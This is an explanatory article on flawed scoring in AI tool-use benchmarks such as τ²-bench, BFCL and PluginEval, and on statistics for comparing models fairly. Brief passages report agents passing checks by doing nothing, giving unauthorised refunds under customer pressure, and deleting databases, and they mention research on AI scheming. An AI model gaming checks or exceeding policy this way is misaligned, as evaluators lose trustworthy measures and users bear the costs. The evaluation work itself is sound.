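In one τ²-bench case, a customer asks for an upgrade, cancels two flight reservations and wants to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two other reservations remain, at $402 and $306, so the model answered $708. It made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state. But it failed because τ²-bench also checked the reply for the text "1628", a reference total that included flights the customer was cancelling.

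This reference can cause both kinds of error, because it rejects the right total and would accept a model that carelessly added up all the reservations. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, also concluded that the total should be $708.

In the other case, a customer wanted to return two orders. The model transferred the customer to a human without calling the return function, and it passed because the reference expected the database to stay unchanged and no other check required a return. The reviewers counted this as a failure. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't explain why the reference expected no change. If the shop's policy ruled out the returns, the transfer may have been the right response.

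A model can pass the state check by doing nothing in any task where it should refuse the request. Some airline tasks in the original τ-bench are like this, and *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an agent that did nothing was correct on 38% of the airline tasks.

### False rejections and false acceptances

Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-bench, eight were false rejections and three were false acceptances. They partly cancel out in the model's score:

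corrected score = official score + (false rejections − false acceptances) / number of tasks

Kimi K2.6's score would rise by 5/112, or 4.5 percentage points. Vaghasiya and colleagues give no such split for the other benchmarks, so with 40 wrong verdicts on BFCL, the model's score there could be anywhere from 20 points too low to 20 points too high.

An evaluator can also calculate a rate for each kind of error:

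false rejection rate = false rejections / all correct results

false acceptance rate = false acceptances / all wrong results

These rates require the number of tasks the model passed, which the audit does not give for τ²-bench. Suppose it was 90 of the 112, a plausible score for a strong model. The results would then be:

| Official verdict | Reviewers: correct | Reviewers: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
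| Accepted | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Rejected | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 95 | 17 | 112 |

The false rejection rate would be 8/95, or 8%, and the false acceptance rate 3/17, or 18%. So a benchmark can have more false rejections than false acceptances and still be worse at catching wrong results than at recognising correct ones. Of the 22 official failures, 8 (36%) would actually be correct results. A developer who studies a strong model's failures to find out what to improve would spend much of that time on faults in the test.

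### Running the same test 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. The model passed between 55 and 73 of the 95 tasks (57.9% to 76.8%). The average was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

This spread includes variation in both the agent's calls and the scoring, which changed between runs because a language model writes a new list of key points for each task and then judges the record against it. A record may fail against a strict list but pass against a looser one. LiveMCPBench has steps written by people, but the default scorer uses them only when it can't generate a list. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is also weaker than the one LiveMCPBench recommends.

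The reruns cannot show how much of the variation came from each source, because both changed every time. To isolate the judge's contribution, an evaluator would have to score the same stored records repeatedly, both with a fixed list of key points and with a new list each time.

If the model had an independent 69.4% chance of passing each of the 95 tasks, the standard deviation of its score across runs would be 4.7 points, or less if some tasks were reliably easier than others. The observed standard deviation is slightly higher, so many tasks must have switched between pass and fail from run to run, unless something affected whole runs at once.

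The gap between the best and worst runs tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is more useful for comparing models. If two models both vary this much and each is run once, a difference of less than about 15 points between their scores could be due to chance. With four runs each, the threshold falls to about 7.5 points.

### How far to trust the audit

The audit tested only one model on each benchmark. Another model would make different calls and might trigger different faults in the scoring, so each error rate depends on the model as well as the benchmark. The audit also can't show whether the errors would change how models rank, since that would require testing at least two models on the same tasks.

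The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. If all three reviewers read every record, each spent less than four minutes on it, which seems short for a long conversation with many calls. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers agreed before settling their differences, or whether they knew the official verdict. They write in one place that the reviewers examined "flagged" instances, and elsewhere that all 496 tasks were reviewed. If the reviewers read only flagged records, they could have missed errors in the rest.

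It is also unclear which τ²-bench tasks the audit covered. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe them as retail tasks, but the $708 case is about flights, and Yano and colleagues list it as an airline task. Vaghasiya and colleagues say they will release their records, which would help to clear this up.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing the Audit* that hidden details of the software can produce an audit's conclusions, which is a reason to want those records. They studied a different kind of audit, which alters the wording of safety tests.

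Two of the audit's four authors work at CoreThink AI, and the paper introduces its own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. This gives them an interest in finding faults in existing benchmarks, though the $708 case shows that at least some of the faults are real. Tool-Veritas checks the state first and uses a judge only for qualities such as clear communication. Its verdicts matched the reviewers' in 95.5% of 420 results from six models on 70 tasks.

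That figure is less impressive than it looks next to the 69% to 90% for the other benchmarks. The reviewers accepted 365 of the 420 results, so a scorer that accepted everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The tasks and models also differed, and Vaghasiya and colleagues advise against using the comparison to rank the benchmarks.

Tool-Veritas rejected 19 correct results (5.2%) and accepted none of the 55 wrong ones. Its errors were unevenly spread across models. The reviewers credited GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-4o-mini with 64 tasks each, while Tool-Veritas credited them with 62, 61 and 58. A scorer that is right 95.5% of the time can therefore put almost six percentage points between models that the reviewers considered equal.

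An automated audit found a similar rate of problems in a much larger set of tests. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, faulty software and bad scoring. The model flagged a major problem in 20.6% of the 3,337 tasks that tested agents or tool use.

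People checked 56 of the major problems the method reported, from several kinds of benchmark, and fully confirmed 73%. Another 18% were partly right. The method also misses problems. On a set of programming tasks, an earlier Claude model found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed independently. The 20.6% is therefore a rough estimate. It also counts flawed tasks rather than wrong verdicts, and a flawed task can still give the right verdict on a particular model.

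### Repairs to τ-bench

The maintainers of τ-bench had begun correcting the benchmark before the July audit. In March 2026, Barres and colleagues released the next version, τ³-Bench, which fixed wrong expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the scoring in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of these corrections came from outside audits, particularly one by Amazon, and some came from Anthropic.

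Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a leaderboard for AI agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers and contradictions with the airline's policy.

Yano and colleagues still found faults in October 2026, and repaired 18 of the 164 airline and retail tasks they took from τ-bench. In several, the customer had more than one payment card and never said which to use, so a model could choose the card in the reference only by luck. Another reference included a journey of seven and a half hours for a customer who wanted one of three hours or less.

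GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.8% on J-tau's six repaired airline tasks, compared with 27.8% on the English originals. J-tau is in Japanese, but the change of language is unlikely to explain the gain, because the same model scored lower in Japanese (85.4%) than in English (95.1%) on the airline tasks that needed no changes.

A scoring fault unrelated to the reference calls had a larger effect on some models. τ-bench treated an empty reply or a badly formatted call as a technical problem, retried the attempt up to three times and left it out of the average if the problem persisted. This favours models that often fail in these ways. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, the highest of the 11 models compared. Its score fell to 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted such replies as failures.

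Simulated customers also cause failures that count against the model. After the repairs, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of its 342 attempts at J-tau's retail tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, attributed 36 of these failures to the simulated customer, 23 to GLM-5.2 and four to the scoring.

### Correcting ConFETTI's labels

ConFETTI, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, is a set of 109 human-written conversations containing 506 turns, each with a reference call. For their paper *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) wanted to use ConFETTI to train a program that picks the cheapest suitable model for each request. They noticed errors in the reference calls and reviewed the whole set.

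They gave GPT-5 each conversation, the available functions and the reference call, and asked whether the call was right. If GPT-5 marked the call wrong, it proposed a correction, which a person could accept, decline or replace with their own. No one reviewed the calls that GPT-5 marked correct.

In two rounds, Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 reference calls, or 14.0%. Fourteen called the wrong function, and 21 had a wrong value in a structured argument. For example, a user asked for the balance of a savings account, but the reference call contained the checking account number. In another, an appointment at 4:20 pm Eastern time became 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20.

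They also clarified the user's words in 86 turns. In all but one, a date lacked a year or month that the reference call assumed. For instance, they would add the year to a request to fly "on the 25th of December" if the reference call specified 2023. Some turns needed both kinds of change, so the total was 138 turns, or 27%.

Their account of the corrections doesn't include models' scores from before and after. Changing 71 of 506 reference calls can move a model's score by at most 14 percentage points, and making the requests clearer could move it further.

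The matching rules made an even bigger difference. Agarwal and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.3-chat answers with BFCL's checker and with their own. On ConFETTI, the score was 0% with BFCL's checker and 53.2% with theirs. BFCL's checker, which was not designed for ConFETTI, stops with an error when a schema uses a common type of nested data, and it rejects other answers because of its strict rules on defaults and list order. On BFCL's own single-turn tasks, the scores were much closer, at 84.1% and 86.7%.

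The new checker accepted 67 of the 2,351 answers to those BFCL tasks that the old one had rejected, and it rejected six that the old one had accepted. Agarwal and colleagues attribute these differences to errors by the old checker, but the new one may be wrong in some cases because it uses a similarity score for some text values.

### Errors that the reviewing model misses

Having GPT-5 choose which reference calls a person reviews saves a lot of time, but it misses errors in the reference calls that GPT-5 also makes. Models related to GPT-5 may make the same errors. Reviewing only the requests on which two models disagree similarly misses the errors that both models make.

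Suppose a test has 1,000 requests and the review leaves 20 wrong reference calls in place. Two models each give the correct call on 900 requests. One is related to the reviewing model and makes the same 20 mistakes as the reference calls, while the other gets those 20 requests right.

| Model | Truly correct | Wrong calls accepted | Correct calls rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the reviewer | 900 | 20 | 0 | 92% |
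| Unrelated | 900 | 0 | 20 | 88% |

The two models are equally accurate, but the related one scores four points higher. This bias could matter in Agarwal and colleagues' study, since six of the eight models they tested are OpenAI's, as is GPT-5. Their results show no obvious sign of it. On the 52 ConFETTI turns in their final test, Qwen-3.5-9B scored highest, at 48.1%, and the OpenAI models scored between 32.7% and 38.5%. However, a bias of a few points would be hard to detect with so few turns.

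All eight models failed 17 of those 52 turns. Some of these requests may be difficult, but the reference calls for turns that every model fails are also worth checking for remaining errors.

The repairs in J-tau may have a similar bias. Yano and colleagues looked for faults by running GLM-5.2 three times on each task and concentrating on tasks it failed at least twice. They acknowledge that this check may reflect biases specific to GLM-5.2. On the 12 repaired retail tasks, GLM-5.2 gained 33.3 points over the English originals, more than any of the other ten models compared. Some of that gain may not come from the repairs, because a model will often do better the next time on tasks that were chosen because it failed them.

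Reviewing only failures also misses false acceptances. *J-tau*'s method would not find a task that GLM-5.2 passed for the wrong reason. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has the same limit because its 150 records were all official failures. It can estimate how many of those failures were scored incorrectly, but not how many successes were.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, acknowledges this problem. Its corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. Reference errors are common among such questions, so checking them is an efficient way to find errors, but the error rate in the whole test is still unknown.

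Checking a random sample of the undisputed items would give an estimate of their error rate. If a person checked 100 randomly chosen ConFETTI reference calls that GPT-5 approved and found four wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among approved calls would be roughly 2% to 10%. The reviewer could then compare those errors with each model's answers to see which models had benefited from them.

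## What hand-picked examples show and what a benchmark adds

Many people compare models by trying a few requests of their own. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users, and found that 82% had tested models this way and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. A handful of examples can be good evidence for some claims but not for others.

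### When one example is enough

A single example can prove that a model is capable of a particular mistake. If an assistant unlocks the front door when someone says good night, its developer needs a safeguard, whether this happens once in fifty requests or once in five thousand.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that the evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. A few confirmed cases may be enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and the main risk is missing other cases. A claim about how often this happens, or how it affects success, needs counts and reliable labels.

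Reading individual records can also reveal kinds of error that a score doesn't show. In τ-bench's airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked for conversations in which a customer talked the assistant into a refund, credit or upgrade that the airline's policy didn't allow. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, completed about the same share of tasks reliably, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

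Examples also let readers check the scoring, as the "grooming" answers from Octopus v3 did. Kirgis and colleagues also used the airline records to check scoring, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that models completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that models had completed only 1.6% of the dropped tasks in all five attempts. The 40.0% may be somewhat too high, because the search started with tasks that almost every model failed, and it could easily miss faults that let models pass wrongly, as the J-tau repairs could.

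### Choosing which examples to show

Suppose a candidate model is right on 60% of requests and a reference model on 80%, and their errors are independent. Over 100 requests, the expected results are:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate right | 48 | 12 |
| Candidate wrong | 32 | 8 |

On 12 of the 100 requests, only the weaker model is right. A developer could show ten of these in a table where the weaker model wins every row, and every row would be accurate. If the developer instead drew ten of the 100 requests at random, the chance that all ten would come from those 12 is less than one in 200 billion.

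Real models share many of their errors, so there may be fewer than 12 such requests. If only four in every 100 were of this kind, the developer would need about 250 requests to find ten, which would still take little effort. Making the models look equal is even easier, because both are right on 48 requests. It therefore matters that the Octopus v3 paper doesn't explain how its ten pictures were chosen.

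Researchers can select examples without meaning to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers, compares that work with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers were impressed when a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird", but they didn't count how often apes produced such combinations or estimate how many would arise by chance. When Herb Terrace systematically counted the different kinds of signing, he found that the apes' signing did not resemble structured language.

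The choice of requests can change which model wins, even when every request is reasonable. Itzhak and colleagues had a language model rewrite programming problems to suit four imaginary users, and had judge models compare the answers from each user's point of view. Judged from a beginner's point of view, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on 3% of the original problems and 77% of the rewritten ones. It won on 6% when the problems were reworded without adding anything about the user. The researchers could not confirm that people agree with the judges on the rewritten problems, and none of the problems involved function calls. Still, it makes sense for people to test models on their own requests to find out which one suits them, but they can't assume the same model will suit someone else.

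A developer can also run several tests and publish only the best result. A model that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting ten random requests all right. If the developer tries ten different sets of ten, the chance that the best score is perfect is 68%.

### Ten out of ten

For a test in October 2026, *驗證模型使用工具的準確率* ("Verifying the accuracy of a model's tool use"), the blogger gilbertlogic (2026) wrote ten requests for a research assistant that could list stored sources, read a document, search the web or import a web page. Seven requests needed a tool call and three needed none. A compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B, running on the blogger's own computer, answered each request once and made the right choice every time. The test did not score arguments or run the calls.

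The blogger had hoped to find a mistake, and warned readers not to conclude that the model is 100% accurate. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty remains. If the ten requests were a random sample and the model's true success rate were *p*, it would get all ten right with probability *p*¹⁰. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the value of *p* that makes this probability 2.5%:

*p*¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

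Ten successes out of ten are therefore compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. The same calculation gives these limits for longer unbroken runs:

| Requests, all correct | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 72 | 95% |
| 368 | 99% |

The first row applies to the blogger's three requests that needed no call, which provide very little evidence about spurious calls.

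Even these limits may be too generous for the blogger's test, because the requests were not a random sample. The blogger wrote them to fit the assistant's current design, so they may be clearer than other users' requests. The ten requests are more useful for rechecking the software after each change. If the model fails one of them after the blogger rewrites a function description, the new description is a good place to look for the cause.

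The most common formula for error bars fails when a model gets every request right. It estimates the standard error of a score *p* over *n* requests as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is zero when *p* is 1, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this problem in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. In simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is also easy to compute and puts the lower limit for ten out of ten at 72%. The 69% limit comes from the "exact" method, which tends to give wider intervals than necessary.

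Larger tests need intervals too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government evaluators, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that gets 87 right is not clearly better.

An interval like this describes performance on similar requests that the evaluator could have drawn instead. It does not cover requests of a different kind, or mistakes in the reference calls.

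### Comparing two models on the same requests

A comparison between two models can be conclusive even if their intervals overlap. When both models answer the same requests, the lead depends only on the requests that only one of them gets right, as in the earlier review of disagreements.

Suppose the models answer 1,000 requests. Both are right on 800, only the candidate is right on 60, only the reference model is right on 40, and neither is right on 100. The candidate scores 86% and the reference model 84%. Let *b* be 60, *c* be 40 and *n* be 1,000:

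lead = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 0.02

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* ≈ 0.01

The lead is two percentage points with a standard error of about one. If the models had answered two different sets of 1,000 requests, the standard error would have been about 1.6 points, because one set might have been easier than the other.

A lead of two standard errors is borderline. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points, so it only just excludes zero. In an exact test, the probability that 100 fair coin tosses would split 60 to 40 or more unevenly is 5.7%, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff. The candidate is probably a little better, but these results don't settle it.

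An evaluator can estimate in advance how many requests a test needs. If the models disagree on 10% of requests and the true lead is two points, the test needs about 2,000 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a one-point lead with the same chance would take nearly 8,000.

The formula is unreliable for very small tests. If the candidate alone is right on three of ten requests and the reference model alone on none, the formula puts the candidate's lead between 2 and 58 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Bonett and Price's adjusted interval for such comparisons, which adds one to *b*, one to *c* and two to *n* before the calculation. The adjusted interval here is −9 to 59 points, so the reference model could still be better.

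Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty. A model may answer the same request differently each time, and a different set of requests might have been easier or harder. Repeated runs reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. For example, the variation among the 23 runs of LiveMCPBench does not show how the model would do on 95 other tasks.

Wang shows how much pairing and repetition help on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. If two models answer each problem once and the analysis is unpaired, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A paired analysis lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

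Many published results give only the scores. Wang's rule of thumb for these is that the standard error of a paired difference is often close to that of a single model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.4 points on PluginEval's 3,000 requests, and the rule gives a standard error of about 0.9 points for that difference. The rule comes from other kinds of test, but the lead would be too small to rank the two models even if the true standard error were half as large.

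Ranking many models involves many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After a correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the example of 1,000 requests, the real standard error would be between 1.7 and 2.5 points, and a two-point lead would be little evidence that one model is better.

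Treating related requests as independent can make the standard error too small. BFCL's 800 multi-turn conversations, for example, include three variants of each basic one, and a model that misunderstands the basic conversation will probably fail the variants too. The evaluator should therefore treat each group of four as a unit when calculating the standard error.

### Benchmarks also select their requests

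A benchmark gives every model the same requests and applies the same rules, so a developer can't pick out the examples on which each model did best. But somebody still decides which requests to include and how many of each kind.

Xu and colleagues tested this by making an easier version of PluginEval, changing the mix of easy, medium and hard requests from 40%, 40% and 20% to 60%, 30% and 10%. The table gives results in percent. Recall is the share of positive requests that a model handled entirely correctly.

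| Model | Recall: original | Recall: easier | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 68.2 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 54.8 | 71.6 | 58.4 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.4 | 52.1 | 74.6 |

Every model gained 14 to 23 points without being changed. The ranking stayed mostly the same, but GPT-5.4 moved slightly ahead of Qwen on accuracy.

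The stated change in the mix of difficulty levels does not fully explain the gains. Claude's recall was 93.9% on easy requests, 65.3% on medium ones and 10.8% on hard ones. Weighting these by the two mixes gives 65.8% and 77.0%, a rise of about 11 points, but its reported recall rose by almost 15. The fall in spurious calls on the negatives is harder to explain. No difficulty level's share fell by more than half, so if the same proportions applied to the negatives, a model's spurious-call rate could have fallen by at most half. GPT-5.4's fell from 33.2% to 4.2%. The two versions must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps because the proportions describe the whole test and not its positives and negatives separately.

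Scores for each difficulty level are more useful than either total, because readers can apply their own weights:

expected score = sum over levels of (share of requests at that level × score at that level)

If 80% of the requests an assistant receives are easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, Claude's expected recall is 0.80 × 93.9 + 0.15 × 65.3 + 0.05 × 10.8, or about 85%. This estimate holds only if the developer's easy requests are about as easy as PluginEval's.

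The choice of benchmark can change the order of models much more. Xu and colleagues also ran four of the models on three older benchmarks, with these accuracies in percent:

| Model | PluginEval | BFCL | APIBench | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.2 | 74.9 | 70.6 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8 | 74.2 | 72.1 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.3 | 73.7 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.1 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 82.6 |

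GPT-5.4 came last on the first two benchmarks but beat DeepSeek by 16 points on NexusRaven. That gap is too large to be chance, although some of the other differences could be. The maker of either model could truthfully report a clear win over the other by choosing the benchmark. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with FunctionGemma, Google's specialist model, which was the best of four models on one set of phone functions and the worst on another.

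### When test items leak

A published benchmark can also stop being a valid test because its requests and answers end up in the training data of later models. A model may then have learned the reference call for "add two cartons of oat milk to my cart" without getting better at handling requests in general. A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test.

Some evaluators put a unique string in their test files so that developers can filter the files out of training data or check whether a model has seen them. The AAIMES Network also recommends keeping some test items private and comparing each model's scores on the private and public parts. A much higher score on the public part would suggest a leak, if the two parts are equally difficult. The network warns that developers can use published items to generate similar training data, so keeping only a few items private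 gives little protection.

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) describes FuncBenchGen, a program that generates new functions and tasks for each evaluation instead of using stored ones. It first creates a graph of which functions need the results of which others, then turns each point in the graph into a function with a description and a random name, such as `func_yep`. The model is given the functions without the graph.

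Suppose a model is told that one variable is 417 and has to find another. It might have to give 417 to `func_yep` and pass the result to a second function, which returns the answer. The model works out the order from the types of input and output listed for each function. Every value is a random three-digit number. A function that receives the wrong input returns a wrong number instead of an error message, so an early mistake can make every later result wrong.

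The evaluator can set the number of functions a task requires, the length of the longest chain and the number of irrelevant functions. GPT-5 did best of the seven models tested, all of which are now outdated. It solved 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions, 38.2% of those that needed ten and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. If each call had been as likely to succeed as in the five-function tasks, it would have solved 53% of the ten-function tasks and 28% of the twenty-function tasks, so the extra calls alone don't explain the drop.

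Models often wrote valid calls but passed an incorrect or outdated value from an earlier step. When Maekawa and colleagues restated all the known values at each step, GPT-5's success rate in that experiment rose from 62.5% to 81.3%.

FuncBenchGen's fresh tasks prevent a model from memorising answers, though a developer could still train a model on thousands of tasks from the same generator. The tasks also leave out much of what makes everyday requests difficult. They don't include vague requests such as "a bit warmer" or requests that fail to specify which lamp, and `func_yep` has no default quantity. A developer of a phone assistant could use the benchmark to test whether a model can keep track of intermediate results, but would need other tests for these everyday difficulties.

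A similar generator for everyday requests could vary the products, places and quantities in a set of templates and compute the reference calls from them. This would make individual answers harder to memorise, but the templates would limit how varied the requests could be.

### Using examples and counts together

An evaluator can keep the benefits of examples without letting anyone pick the flattering ones. One procedure for comparing two models is:

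1. Decide which requests matter, and write down the schemas, acceptable answers, treatment of defaults and language rules before running either model. State the main comparison and the number of requests as well.
2. Draw the requests at random from a larger collection, such as users' past requests. If a rare kind is important, draw extra ones and give each less weight in the overall score.
3. Run both models on the same requests, several times if possible, and store every output with the model version and settings.
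4. Report how many requests both models got right, only one got right and neither got right, with an interval for the difference. Give missed calls, spurious calls and wrong values separately.
5. Use a random seed, a number that fixes what a random draw will select, to choose the examples for display.
6. Publish the remaining outputs too, so that others can rescore them.

Several of these steps are already common advice. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also produced the blog post, describes writing down and approving the plan in advance as best practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes questions about how evaluators selected test items and dealt with optional stopping. Optional stopping is a problem because an evaluator who checks the score after every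 50 requests and stops as soon as the favoured model is ahead will find a lead too often.

The network's guidance also advises against adjusting prompts or settings on the requests that produce the final score. It suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustments as a starting point and the rest for the final test, but adds that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. With 1,000 requests, that split would leave only 200 to 300 for the final test. If the models disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the lead would be about two percentage points, twice as large as with all 1,000. An evaluator with little to adjust should use most of the requests for the final test.

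Ten examples drawn from all the requests may not be very informative. In the earlier case, where the models disagreed on 100 of 1,000 requests, ten random examples would include no disagreements about a third of the time. It is better to draw a few from each of the four groups and print the group's size next to them. Readers would then see three requests that only the candidate got right, out of 60, and three that only the reference model got right, out of 40.

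Xu and colleagues published the seed, 20260725, that they used to pick 300 of PluginEval's reference calls for human review. A published seed lets anyone with the same data and program repeat the draw, but it doesn't prove that the evaluator tried only one seed. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a study of methods for explaining a model's decisions, points out that people can try several seeds and report the best. The resulting selection often looks ordinary because results vary so much between seeds. The evaluator should therefore announce the seed before the models run, or use a number that nobody can know in advance, such as the result of a future lottery.

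Publishing every output conflicts with keeping test items private, and it can expose personal information if the requests came from real users. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the full records. To limit leaks of test items, the evaluator can split the test at random and publish everything from one part but only the scores from the other. When the private part needs replacing, the evaluator can publish its requests and outputs too, so readers can check the old scores.
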